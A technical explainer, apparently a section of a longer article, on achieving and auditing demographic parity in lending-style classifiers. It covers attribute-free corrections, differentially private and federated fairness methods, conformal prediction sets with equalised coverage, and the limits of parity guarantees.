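- If the bank doesn't know the attribute in the calibration data either, it has to guess it with a model trained on other records. It can then only estimate each group's approval rate.

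### Replacing the group with a probability

Let τ_s(x) be the probability that a person with features x belongs to group s, and let π_s be the group's share of the population. If the classifier g uses only the features, the share of group s that receives label k is E[τ_s(X) · 1{g(X) = k}]/π_s. In their 2025 paper on classification, Chzhen and colleagues subtract the overall rate of label k and write the gap as

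P(g(X) = k | S = s) − P(g(X) = k) = E[ (τ_s(X)/π_s − 1) · 1{g(X) = k} ].

Each person who receives label k contributes a weight, and everyone else contributes zero. The weight depends on τ_s, the probability that the person belongs to group s. With two equally large groups, an approved applicant who belongs to group A with probability 0.8 has a weight of 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6 for that group. The weight is zero at a probability of 0.5 and −0.6 at 0.2. Parity requires the weights of the approved applicants to sum to zero. If the bank observes the attribute, τ_s is either 0 or 1, so the weights are −1 and 1, and averaging them is equivalent to comparing the number of approved applicants in each group.

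The gap is still a sum over individual people, so the method of multipliers works as before. With two labels and two equally large groups, the most accurate fair rule approves when

p₁(x) ≥ 1/2 + δ(2τ_A(x) − 1),

where p₁(x) is now the probability of repayment given the features alone. With a δ of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.6 for applicants whose features place them in A with certainty and 0.4 for those who are certainly in B. These are the cut-offs for exact parity in the lending example. Everyone else gets a cut-off in between. An applicant with a 90% probability of belonging to A needs 0.58, and one with a 10% probability needs 0.42.

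The correction therefore favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it. A member of B whose features are typical of A gets almost the same cut-off as most members of A.

### Fitting the multipliers one person at a time

To find the multipliers, Chzhen and co-authors minimise a smoothed version of the function H. Let λ_ks and ν_ks be non-negative multipliers for the upper and lower limits on the gap for label k in group s, and let ε_s be the tolerance for that group. With θ for the smoothing temperature, the function is

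F(λ, ν) = E[ θ log Σ_k exp(a_k(X)/θ) ] + Σ_k Σ_s ε_s (λ_ks + ν_ks),

where a_k(x) = p_k(x) − Σ_s (λ_ks − ν_ks)(τ_s(x)/π_s − 1).

The classifier then draws its label at random, giving label k the probability q_k(x) = exp(a_k(x)/θ) / Σ_j exp(a_j(x)/θ).

Once the bank has models for p_k and τ_s and knows the group shares, it needs only features to minimise F. A single unlabeled record gives an unbiased estimate of the slope. In the direction of λ_ks, this estimate is

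ε_s − q_k(x)(τ_s(x)/π_s − 1).

Suppose the current rule approves an applicant with probability 0.9, and the applicant belongs to A with probability 0.8. With equal groups and a tolerance of 0.05, the estimated slope is 0.05 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.49. The bank takes a small step against the slope, which raises the multiplier and makes the rule slightly less likely to approve people who resemble A. It can then discard the record and wait for the next applicant.

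### Why a low value of F isn't enough

The slope of F measures the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate, so the bank needs multipliers at which F is nearly flat. Most theory of stochastic gradient descent instead bounds how far F is above its minimum. In their 2024 paper on regression, Chzhen and colleagues show why this bound is too weak. The two quantities are related by

‖∇F‖² ≤ 2M (F − F_min),

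where M limits how quickly the slope can change. After T records, the error in F is typically of order 1/√T. With a fixed M, the bound on the slope is then only of order T^(−1/4), or about 0.1 for 10,000 records instead of 0.01. But M isn't fixed. It is proportional to 1/θ, and the bank has to lower the temperature as T grows to keep the loss in accuracy small. If θ shrinks like 1/√T, M grows like √T and the bound on the slope doesn't shrink at all.

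They therefore use SGD3, an algorithm by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu that makes the slope small. Each round of the algorithm adds a penalty for moving away from the previous round's solution, and the penalty's weight doubles each round. The penalties make the function curve more sharply around its minimum, so an approximate solution has a smaller slope. Where a multiplier is zero, the slope may not be zero, so their analysis uses the distance a step would move the multipliers after negative values are reset to zero.

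In the regression paper, the method rounds predictions to a grid and treats each grid value as a label. If the probabilities τ_s and the expected outcomes are known, the excess over the tolerance and the excess risk are both of order 1/√T, up to logarithms. The constant grows with

σ = √( Σ_s (1 − π_s)/π_s ),

which is 1.4 for two equal groups and 3.0 when the smaller group makes up 10%. The unequal population therefore needs about 4.6 times as many records for the same leading term.

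The classification paper proves similar bounds. It assumes Slater's condition, which requires some classifier to satisfy every constraint with strict inequality. Approving everyone meets this condition for any positive tolerance, because it makes the gap zero. No classifier can meet it at exact parity, so the bank has to choose a small positive tolerance. According to the regression paper, a tolerance as small as 1/√T doesn't worsen the rate.

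The random draw matters most in small samples. The theory sets θ at about 8 log₂(T)/T, where T is the number of records. With 1,000 records, θ is about 0.08, and an applicant whose repayment probability is 0.05 above the cut-off still has a 22% chance of refusal. With 10,000 records, the same applicant's chance of refusal is below 0.1%.

### When the group predictor is wrong

In practice, a bank has to estimate τ_s, and the error in this estimate adds to the parity bound in both papers by Chzhen and colleagues and in the analysis by Xian and Zhao. The extra term is a root-mean-square distance between the estimated and true weights, and more unlabeled records don't reduce it. If the bank observes the attribute, errors in the weights can come only from the group shares, which are easy to estimate. Without the attribute, the parity bound still holds for arbitrary scores p̂_k, but not for arbitrary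 estimates of τ_s.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of applicant and two equally large groups.

| Kind of applicant | True probability of belonging to A | Predicted probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | approve |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | approve |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | deny |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | deny |

According to the predictions, the bank approves (0.7 + 0.3)/2.0 = 50% of A and 50% of B. It actually approves (0.9 + 0.3)/2.0 = 60% of A and 40% of B. The predictor gets the overall share of A right and is off by only 0.1 on average, but its probabilities are too close to 0.5 for the two kinds of applicant whose group is easiest to tell. If the unlabeled sample contains only features, making it larger would not correct this error.

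If the calibration data include the attribute, the bank can measure the real rates and see the gap of 20 percentage points. It can then use the predictor only to shape the rule, and choose the multipliers by counting actual members of each group. The predictor is fixed before the count, and the rule has only a few adjustable numbers. Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory therefore gives a parity bound of order 1/√N for any scores and any group predictor, as in the bounds by Hou and Zhang for classifiers that don't take the group as an input. A poor predictor then lowers accuracy but doesn't weaken the parity bound. At worst, no useful rule meets the tolerance and the bank has to give everyone the same decision.

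Without such data, a bank's parity guarantee depends on how well the bank can learn τ_s. Learning τ_s is as hard as learning the scores, so with many features the parity bound can become as weak as the accuracy bound.

The average predicted probability for a group also has to match the share used for that group. Suppose the predicted probabilities for A average 0.6, but the bank uses a share of 0.5. For any classifier with two labels, the two estimated gaps for A then add up to 0.6/0.5 − 1 = 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more. No classifier can meet a tolerance of 0.05 on these estimates, even one that approves everyone and is therefore perfectly fair. The bank can avoid this by using the average prediction in the unlabeled sample as the share.

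### Results without the attribute

The experiments in both papers used simple models. In the regression paper, Chzhen and colleagues predicted law students' grades and communities' crime rates with linear regression, and ethnicity with logistic regression. They compared their method with one by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu that works during training and took 13.5 hours to run. Their method did as well or better, even when the other method could train on outcomes that theirs did not use. Making several passes over the same unlabeled records also improved the results, although the theory uses each record only once.

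For classification, they used the crime data and 2,000 records from Adult, and predicted both the labels and the groups with logistic regression. Over ten repetitions, the trade-off between risk and unfairness was competitive with that of the fairlearn package. They calculated unfairness from the recorded groups, so the results include any harm from errors in the group predictor. But each test set had only about 400 records, too few to distinguish exact parity from a gap of a few percentage points. Sex and ethnicity may also be easier to predict in these datasets than sensitive attributes are elsewhere.

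### Differential privacy

A bank that knows the attribute may still have to protect the people in its data. A fitted cut-off can lie right next to one applicant's score, so someone who knew all the other records might be able to work out that applicant's score. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn in this way. Let M be an algorithm that uses random noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private with parameters κ and ω if, for every such pair and every set V of possible outputs,

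P(M(D) ∈ V) ≤ e^κ P(M(D′) ∈ V) + ω.

A smaller κ gives stronger privacy. If κ is 0.46 and ω is 0.00001, replacing one person's record can make an output at most 1.58 times as likely, apart from an extra probability of one in 100,000. This protects the people in the data from anyone who sees the finished classifier, but it doesn't hide a new applicant's group from the bank.

*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) adds this protection to the method of Denis and colleagues. Its algorithm, DP2DP, corrects scores that are already private.

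1. Train the scores with a private method, or add noise to the estimated probabilities afterwards.
2. Calculate the group shares in the unlabeled sample and add normally distributed noise. One person changes a share by at most 1/N, so a little noise is enough.
3. Smooth Ĥ in the same way as F, with temperature θ, and minimise it in small steps. Each step uses a random batch of records and adds noise to the slope. After each step, move any multiplier that has left a fixed range back to the nearest end of it.
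4. Return the label with the highest adjusted value, using the noisy shares and multipliers.

The labeled and unlabeled samples contain different people, so each person's data enter only one part of the procedure. The whole procedure is therefore as private as its less private part.

DP2DP's privacy theorem seems to overstate the protection of people in small groups, because it assumes that everyone is sampled at the same rate. The algorithm fills its batches by choosing a group, each with equal probability, and then a random member of that group. If a group makes up 10% of the sample, each member enters the batches five times as often as under uniform sampling.

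### What privacy costs in parity

*Fairness Meets Privacy* bounds the average unfairness by

ε + C₁/√N + C₂ exp(−γ/θ) + an optimisation error.

The second term is the usual sampling error. The third arises because the multipliers balance the smoothed decisions, whereas the final classifier uses the ordinary maximum. The last term includes the privacy noise and shrinks as the algorithm takes more steps. With N² steps and a temperature proportional to 1/log N, the bound becomes

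E[U(ĝ)] ≤ ε + C log(N)/√N

for any starting scores. Privacy and smoothing therefore add only a logarithmic factor to the rate of Denis and colleagues.

The proof requires N² steps, or 100 million for 10,000 unlabeled records, because it bounds the slope using the function's distance from its minimum. Chzhen and colleagues avoid this approach by using SGD3. The added noise doesn't have to keep increasing with the number of steps. The multipliers stay within a fixed range and the bank publishes only their final values, so the noise in later steps hides what earlier steps revealed. The privacy loss stops growing after on the order of N log N steps.

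The experiments ran for only 100 steps, at a temperature of 0.00001. With these settings, six labels and multipliers of at most 0.1, the last term of the bound is above 800, although unfairness can't exceed 1. The good results are therefore evidence for the algorithm but don't test the theorem.

On simulated data with six labels and 2,000 unlabeled records, DP2DP without noise performed almost the same as the method of Denis and colleagues. With noise, at a κ of 0.46, it stayed close to both, even when group and label were very strongly linked. Say and co-authors also compared it with earlier private methods on Adult, at κ values of 0.5 and 1, and it made fewer mistakes with similar or lower unfairness. They didn't cover classifiers that have to work without the sensitive attribute, which they call an important and challenging open problem.

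### Records on several servers

Hospitals or banks may want to fit a common classifier without pooling their records. Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, develop a method for this with two labels and two groups. Each institution's server first releases noisy estimates of the group shares and the scores, and a central server combines them into common scores. The institutions' servers then apply these scores to separate calibration records and release noisy counts, which the central server uses to choose the cut-offs. Servers with more data or weaker privacy requirements get more weight.

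To choose a single shift δ for the common classifier, the central server has to estimate the gap in approval rates at many possible values of δ. Each server divides the range of possible shifts into small intervals and counts the people in each group whose decision would change within each interval. It also counts them over pairs of neighbouring intervals, runs of four, and so on, and adds noise to every count. With 1,024 intervals, the central server can estimate the number of people beyond any point from about ten noisy counts instead of up to 1,024. The noise can make the estimated gap rise where it should fall, so the central server smooths out these reversals before choosing δ.

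For a single server, Xue and Yu propose a shortcut that adds one random number to the estimated gap at every shift and picks the smallest shift that brings the noisy gap within the tolerance. The unfairness then exceeds the tolerance by an amount of order 1/√N + 1/(Nκ), up to logarithms. With 1,000 calibration records per group, a κ of 1 and an ω of 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.01, roughly half the ordinary sampling error in the gap. If κ is 0.1, the noise is ten times as large and becomes the main source of unfairness.

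However, the shortcut doesn't seem to meet the definition of differential privacy. The estimated gap jumps only at values that belong to individual calibration records, so a non-zero shift reveals one of those values exactly. In the example with a κ of 1, the shortcut can output a particular person's value with a probability of up to about 4%. If someone else replaced that person, the same output would normally be impossible, and the definition allows such outputs only with a probability of ω, which is 0.00001 here. The multi-server version avoids this problem by adding separate noise to every count.

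Xue and Yu also bound accuracy, which the DP2DP theorems don't do. They split the excess fair-risk into the error of ordinary classification, the extra error from keeping the scores private, the error in finding the shift, and the extra error from keeping that step private. These bounds require smooth probabilities and a margin condition. With several servers, even the parity bound includes the error in the scores, so it isn't distribution-free.

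Spreading the same data over more servers makes the privacy noise more damaging, because each server has fewer records among which to hide any one person's. When Xue and Yu divided 7,200 simulated records among one to five servers, the error rate rose with the number of servers. On Adult and a law school dataset, both of their algorithms kept the average measured gap below the tolerance, and their accuracy approached that of a fair classifier without privacy as κ increased. Xue and Yu ran the multi-server version on these two datasets with only one server. Both algorithms still need each applicant's group at decision time. If the group is missing, Xue and Yu suggest predicting it from the features, but the parity bound would then depend on the predictor's errors again.

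## Is equal inclusion the right kind of fairness for sets of labels?

Demographic parity for sets of labels requires equal inclusion, which means that each label appears in the same share of sets in every group. In most research on fair label sets, the requirement is instead that the sets contain the true label equally often in every group. A bank can meet either requirement exactly and still be far from meeting the other.

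### Conformal prediction and equalised coverage

Coverage is the probability that a set contains the true label, and it equals one minus the risk. Conformal prediction is a method for building sets with a chosen coverage.

Suppose the bank wants 90% coverage and has 999 labeled records that it didn't use for training. It looks up the score the model gave each person's actual outcome and sorts these scores from highest to lowest. The 900th score becomes the threshold, and a new applicant's set contains every label whose score is at least that high. If the applicant comes from the same population and there are no ties, the score of their true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore reaches the threshold with 90% probability, on average over calibration samples. This holds for any data distribution and any scores, though poor scores lead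 to large sets.

The 90% coverage is an average over the whole population, so coverage may be higher in one group and lower in another. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed equalised coverage, which requires the same coverage in every group. The bank achieves it by calibrating a separate threshold on each group's labeled records. Without ties, a group's coverage then exceeds the target by at most 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of labeled calibration records from that group.

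Romano and colleagues tested the idea on prediction intervals for how much 15,656 survey respondents used medical services. When they added the same margin to every prediction, the intervals had the same length in both groups but covered 92.0% of non-white and 87.1% of white respondents. Calibrating each group separately brought coverage to about 90% in both, but the intervals then had an average length of 3.15 for white respondents and 2.74 for non-white respondents.

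Other versions of the criterion are stricter. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) calls equalised coverage a "pragmatic compromise", because no method can guarantee coverage for every combination of features without strong assumptions. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) instead compares coverage between groups among people with the same true outcome, and finds that making it equal is generally incompatible with equalised coverage.

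### How inclusion, size and coverage are related

In group s, the average size of the sets and their coverage are

E[ |Γ(X, s)| | S = s ] = Σ_k P( k ∈ Γ(X, s) | S = s ),

P( Y ∈ Γ(X, s) | S = s ) = Σ_k E[ p_k(X, s) · 1{k ∈ Γ(X, s)} | S = s ].

The first line shows why equal inclusion also makes the average set sizes equal. The second line weights each included label by its true conditional probability, so two groups with the same inclusion rates can have different coverage.

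Because coverage depends on these probabilities, calibrating it requires labeled data, while Cohen and colleagues can correct inclusion rates without knowing any outcomes. The bank could use scores instead of the probabilities, but its estimate of coverage would then be only as accurate as the scores, as with equal opportunity.

The two populations from the earlier examples show how much the criteria can differ. The populations are the same except in group B, where repayment probabilities range from 0 to 0.8 in the lending example and from 0 to 0.4 in the second population.

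| Population and rule | "Will repay" included in A and B | Average size in A and B | Coverage in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending example, uncorrected sets | 72.5%, 47.5% | 1.20, 1.20 | 80.5%, 80.5% |
| Second population, optimal fair rule | 33.3%, 33.3% | 1.00, 1.00 | 64.4%, 68.9% |
| Second population, coverage equalised at 90% | 85.5%, 29.3% | 1.46, 1.29 | 90%, 90% |

The first row shows that equal size doesn't imply equal inclusion. The uncorrected sets have equal size and equal coverage, because B is a mirror image of A, but "will repay" appears 25 percentage points more often in A.

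In the second row, inclusion is equal but coverage is not. The third of group A that gets "will repay" repays 87% of the time, and the rest of A defaults 53% of the time. In B, those who get "will repay" repay 33% of the time, and the rest default 87% of the time. The same label is therefore much more reliable in one group than in the other.

### Conformal Fairness: a limit on inclusion gaps on top of coverage

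A bank can ask for both high coverage and similar inclusion rates. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose which labels count as advantages, such as "approved", and set a tolerance ε. For demographic parity, the rates at which the sets include such a label may differ by at most ε between any two groups. The framework also covers other criteria, including equal opportunity.

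In the version with a separate threshold for each label, the search works as follows.

1. Find the ordinary conformal threshold for the desired coverage, using labeled records.
2. For each chosen label, consider this threshold and a range of lower ones.
3. At each threshold, count the share of every group whose score for the label reaches it, and calculate the largest difference between groups, with a small allowance for sampling.
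4. Keep the highest threshold at which this difference is at most ε.

For demographic parity, only the first step uses outcomes. Thresholds can only go down, so the sets can only gain labels, and coverage stays at or above its target. A solution always exists, because a low enough threshold puts the label in everyone's set. Each threshold is the same for all groups, so the bank doesn't need to know an applicant's group when it makes a decision.

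*FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to records that several institutions hold separately. It also shows how much data the search needs to return anything better than the lowest threshold. With one institution, each group must have at least 2/ε records, which is 40 at a tolerance of ε = 0.05, and with 48 institutions that minimum rises to 1,920 in total.

These minimum numbers are much too small to limit the gap reliably. The allowance in step 3 is 1/(m + 1) for a group with m calibration records, or about 0.001 for 1,000 people, while the sampling error of an inclusion rate near one half is typically about 0.016. Vadlamani and colleagues' interval for the inclusion rate is correct on average over calibration samples at a threshold fixed in advance, but the interval computed from the bank's own sample may not contain the true rate. The fitted classifier's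 gap can therefore exceed the tolerance, as can the gap for Cohen and colleagues' corrected sets. For one label and two groups of 1,000 people, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives an allowance of 0.094 that holds with 95% probability. In an experiment on a social network with four groups and about 2,200 calibration records, Vadlamani and colleagues measured gaps slightly above a tolerance of 0.10.

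Enforcing equal inclusion makes the sets larger. When Vadlamani and colleagues applied a version of the four-fifths rule to a census task with four income brackets and nine racial groups, the average set grew from 2.2 labels to 2.7 with a separate threshold for each label, and to 3.6 with one threshold for all labels. On a task with six levels of education, it grew from 3.0 to 4.7 even with separate thresholds. In some of the education experiments with a single threshold, the only solution was to return all six labels for everyone.

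Part of this growth comes from using the same thresholds for every group. Suppose the bank wants coverage of at least 90% and inclusion gaps of at most 0.10 for both labels in the second population. With common thresholds, it has to return both labels for 90% of applicants, for an average set size of 1.90. With a separate threshold for each label and group, the optimal fair rule achieves 90% overall coverage and exact parity with an average set size of 1.56. The reduction was smaller in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment on the education task, where letting the thresholds depend on the group reduced the average set from 5.0 labels to 4.8 at a demographic parity tolerance of 0.10.

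### Should groups have equal coverage or equal set sizes?

Romano and colleagues defend equalised coverage as an honest way to report how uncertain a model's predictions are. If the model predicts poorly for one group, that group's intervals become visibly wider, which may prompt decision makers to collect more data or measure more useful features. They accept that some people will see unequal lengths as unfair in themselves, but they don't want to hide the difference in information. They suggest that intervals with both equal coverage and equal length could be a marker of truly fair treatment.

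Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) object in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that coverage doesn't measure outcomes. Someone usually has to pick one label from the set, and fairness then depends on whether the sets improve these decisions equally for every group. Earlier research found that people's accuracy depends more on set size than on coverage. If the model is less accurate for one group, a common threshold tends to give that group lower coverage. Equalising coverage then makes that group's sets larger and the other group's smaller, so the sets give less help to the group for which the model was already less accurate.

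This side effect is common but does not always occur. In the second population, outcomes are harder to predict in A, yet a common threshold with 90% coverage overall covers 91% of A and 89% of B. The average set sizes under that threshold are 1.50 for A and 1.25 for B, and equalising coverage brings them closer, to 1.46 and 1.29.

### The trials with human participants

Cresswell and colleagues tested their argument in preregistered randomised trials with 600 paid participants, 200 for each of three tasks.

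- In the photo task, participants saw a picture of a person for one second and chose among 20 occupations. The groups were four age categories, one of them "unknown".
- In the biography task, they read a short biography and chose among ten occupations. The groups were women and men.
- In the audio task, they heard an actor speak a short phrase and chose among eight emotions. The groups were again women and men.

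The groups describe the people in the photos, texts and recordings, not the participants. Each task had 200 participants. Fifty worked without help, and the rest were split equally among three kinds of label set, all with a target coverage of about 90%. The first kind used one common threshold to fix the average set size, the rule Denis and Hebiri studied. The second used ordinary conformal prediction, and the third equalised coverage across the groups. After 20 practice questions, every participant answered 50 more, giving 30,000 answers in total.

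For each group, Cresswell and colleagues divided the odds of a correct answer with sets by the odds without them, after adjusting for the difficulty of the question. The last column of the table shows the largest of these odds ratios divided by the smallest. A value of 1 means the sets helped all groups equally.

| Task | Kind of set | Coverage gap (points) | Size gap (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
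|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Fixed average size | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Photos | Ordinary conformal | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photos | Equalised coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Fixed average size | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Ordinary conformal | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equalised coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Audio | Fixed average size | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
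| Audio | Ordinary conformal | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Audio | Equalised coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Equalised coverage distributed the benefit less evenly than ordinary conformal prediction in all three tasks. Its sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for photos of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photos of older people, although the drop was not statistically significant.

Cresswell and colleagues conclude that practitioners should aim to give every group the same average number of labels (equalised set size) or single-label sets equally often. The trials support this recommendation less strongly than they support the criticism of equalised coverage. None of the methods was designed to equalise set sizes across groups, so the recommendation relies on a correlation across nine combinations of task and method. The biography task is a clear exception, because its sets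 with a fixed average size were almost exactly as large for women as for men, but their benefit was as uneven as with equalised coverage. The ratio also can't fall below 1, so chance alone pushes it upwards, especially with four groups.

### A follow-up with language models

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) extended the comparison to five ways of building conformal sets and added a fourth task, predicting income brackets from census data. It replaced human participants with language models, which cost as little as one dollar for 60,000 answers, compared with about £1,500 in payments for 30,000 answers in the human trials.

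They first checked the substitute against the human results. The table shows the percentage by which the most helped group's benefit exceeded the least helped group's.

| Task | People, ordinary conformal | People, equalised coverage | Models, ordinary conformal | Models, equalised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 26 | 51 | 9 | 38 |
| Biographies | 12 | 33 | 7 | 8 |
| Audio | 1 | 28 | 11 | 79 |

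The models reproduced the ranking of the two methods in every task but not the size of the effects. Liu and colleagues present them as a cheap first test for finding where human trials are worth the money.

In each of the four tasks, methods with a smaller size gap tended to spread the benefit more evenly, while methods with a smaller coverage gap tended to spread it less evenly. Each trend comes from only five methods. Liu and colleagues favour label-clustered conformal prediction, which clusters labels of similar difficulty and calibrates one threshold per cluster, shared by all groups. Its benefits were among the most evenly spread on average, and it was more helpful than its closest rival, which returned larger sets in most tasks.

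### Averages can hide differences within groups

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, give a reason for caution about both criteria. Suppose women get 1.4 labels on average in an easy-to-predict occupation and 3.2 in a hard one, while men get 1.2 and 3.0. Women get larger sets in both occupations. But if 80% of the women and only 40% of the men work in the easy one, the overall averages are 1.76 for women and 2.28 for men, so men appear to get larger sets. They found many such reversals in real data. In a census task, nearly all the large reversals disappeared when they reweighted the groups to make them comparable.

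Equal coverage can hide differences in the same way. On biographies, sets with equalised coverage for women and men still had coverage gaps between the two groups of up to 16 percentage points within a single occupation. Gao and colleagues reduced the largest gap to 9 points by adjusting the scores before calibration, and the average set grew by only 0.01 labels. Equal inclusion can hide such gaps too, since inclusion rates are also averages over a whole group.

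### What the trials imply for equal inclusion

Neither Cresswell and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested sets that include each label at the same rate in every group. Such sets have the same average size in every group, so the evidence for equal sizes gives them some support. But moving labels between groups to equalise these rates, which the methods in these studies didn't do, can make the sets less useful to the person reading them. In the second population, the optimal fair rule gives "will repay" to a third of group B, and two thirds of these applicants default. A loan officer who trusted the label would make many more mistakes with it in B than in A. A trial could measure this harm directly by giving some participants sets with equal inclusion.

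The trials also measured only correct answers, which makes sense when the set helps someone identify an emotion or an occupation, but sometimes people benefit from being shown the label itself. Suppose a careers website shows each visitor a short list of suggested jobs, and "surgeon" appears for 8% of men and 3% of women. Equal coverage would permit this difference as long as men's and women's lists were equally likely to contain the job the visitor eventually chooses. Equal set size would also permit it, but equal inclusion would not.

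## What does the parity guarantee leave unsettled?

The guarantee limits only the largest difference between groups in how often they receive a label. A bank can bring that difference close to zero and still make decisions that many people would call unfair. The law also forbids the correction for some uses.

### Error rates

In the lending example, repayment probabilities run from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. Parity raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 in group A and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 in group B, which changes more than the approval rates.

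| Share | A before | B before | A with parity | B with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 62.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 78% | 61% | 67% | 75% |
| Approved, of those who would default | 39% | 22% | 25% | 33% |
| Repaying, of those approved | 75% | 65% | 80% | 60% |

Before the correction, an applicant who would repay had a better chance of a loan in A. Afterwards, such an applicant has a better chance in B. A simple identity ties these figures together:

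true positive rate = approval rate × repayment rate of the approved / repayment rate of the whole group.

Overall, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. If the two groups have equal approval rates and equal true positive rates, approved applicants in A will repay 1.5 times as often as those in B. A useful rule can therefore equalise approval rates, true positive rates and repayment rates among approved applicants only if both groups have the same overall repayment rate.

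*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* objects that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when outcomes differ between groups. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would lend to 60% of A and 40% of B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Equal opportunity, the criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro prefer, always allows a perfect predictor. It also adds fewer mistakes here than parity does, 56 per 10,000 applicants compared with 125. With cut-offs of about 0.56 and 0.43, the bank approves 71% of the people in each group who would repay, which leaves an eight-point gap in approval rates.

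Defenders of parity can reply that the recorded outcomes may be biased. Suppose an employer hires from two groups, A and B, of equal size and ability, but supervisors record only two thirds of the good performers in B as good. A model that exactly reproduces these records satisfies equal opportunity as measured against them, because it selects everyone recorded as good, but it rejects a third of the good performers in B.

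Enforcing parity corrects this particular error. A well-trained model gives each person in B a score equal to two thirds of their true probability of doing well. The parity rule that is most accurate according to these scores has cut-offs of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. Both correspond to a true probability of 0.6, so equally able applicants again get the same decision.

The repair works only if the groups are equally able and supervisors overlook good performers in B at random. The employer can't check either condition from the data. If supervisors mostly overlook part-time workers, for example, the ranking within B is also wrong, and no cut-off for the group can fix it. Hardt and co-authors show that some situations that intuitively call for different notions of fairness have the same joint distribution of outcome, group and score, so no test based on that distribution can tell them apart. Choosing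 between parity and equal opportunity requires outside evidence about how the outcomes were recorded.

### Who is chosen within a group

Parity constrains what share of each group the bank approves, but not which members it approves. Suppose a software fault shuffles the scores among the applicants in B. The distribution of scores doesn't change, so the cut-offs don't either, and the bank still approves half of each group. But the share of approved applicants in B who repay falls from 60% to 40%, and the most reliable applicants in B have no better chance of a loan than the least reliable.

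*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives several examples in which parity holds but the result is blatantly unfair to individuals. Hardt and co-authors point out that this can happen without anyone intending it, simply because a lender has little training data on one group.

They also argue that their own criterion makes the decision maker worse off when its predictions are poor, and so gives it a reason to improve them. In the lending example, parity does this as well. Suppose the bank knows nothing about applicants in B except that 40% of them repay. Without a constraint, it refuses them all, and its ignorance adds about 560 mistakes per 10,000 applicants. Under parity, it has to approve half of them at random, and its ignorance adds 1,000 mistakes. Under equal opportunity, its ignorance adds about 1,240. The incentive is somewhat weaker under parity than under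 equal opportunity, but much stronger than with no constraint.

A bank can detect the problem with few outcomes. If it follows 200 approved applicants from B, the standard error of their repayment rate is about 3.5 percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 40%.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is individual fairness, which requires the rule to give similar people similar chances of each outcome. The user specifies a distance between any two people, and the difference between their chances can't exceed that distance (a Lipschitz condition). Such a rule comes close to parity on its own when the groups are close in earthmover distance, the average distance one would have to move the members of one group to turn it into the other.

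If the distance between two applicants is the difference in their repayment probabilities, the earthmover distance between A and B is 0.2. Any individually fair rule then has a gap in approval rates of at most 20 percentage points. Approving each applicant with a chance equal to their repayment probability reaches that limit, with approval rates of 60% and 40%. To reach parity, the bank has to treat some similar people differently, and Dwork and colleagues give techniques for preserving as much individual fairness as possible when it does. Hardt and co-authors note that a suitable distance is hard to find in practice.

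### Changes after deployment

The theorem assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the unlabeled sample. Suppose every score in B later rises by 0.05, perhaps because incomes in that group have grown. With the old cut-off of 0.4, the bank now approves 56% of B but still 50% of A.

To restore parity, the bank refits the cut-offs on recent applications, which don't need outcome labels. The cut-offs move to 0.575 and 0.425, and the approval rate becomes 53% in both groups. An audit of 1,000 new applicants per group would detect a gap of six percentage points about 80% of the time, so a lender with a steady flow of applications can monitor parity almost continuously.

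A change in the outcomes is harder to notice. Suppose a recession lowers every B applicant's chance of repaying by ten percentage points, while the features on the application forms stay the same. The scores don't change, so the approval rates stay equal and the classifier still passes the parity audit. But the repayment rate of approved applicants in B falls from 60% to 50%. Fresh unlabeled data can't help, because the bank needs new outcomes to retrain its scores.

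The classifier may also change the population it was built for. Applicants who learn where the cut-offs are may pay off debts or stop applying, and every recalibration may set off another response. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) study a setting in which people choose how to behave based on the consequences of classification. Penn and Patty first equalise error rates between groups by randomising some decisions, then adjust the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until both groups behave alike.

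Once the groups behave the same way, their rates of positive outcomes are equal, and equal error rates no longer conflict with equal precision. But the same decision may then have different consequences for different groups. A lender following this design might charge approved applicants from one group a lower interest rate than those from the other, which replaces one form of unequal treatment with another.

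### Small and overlapping groups

The parity bound depends on the number of unlabeled records in the smallest group, which shrinks as people are divided more finely. With 10,000 records, two equal groups and an approval rate near one half, fitting the cut-offs leaves an average gap in approval rates of less than one percentage point. If the bank instead enforces parity across all combinations of two sexes, five ethnic categories and four age bands, it has 40 groups. Even if the groups are equally large, each contains only 250 records, and the largest gap between any two is typically about 14 points. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, applied to each group, bounds this largest gap at 24 points with 95% probability.

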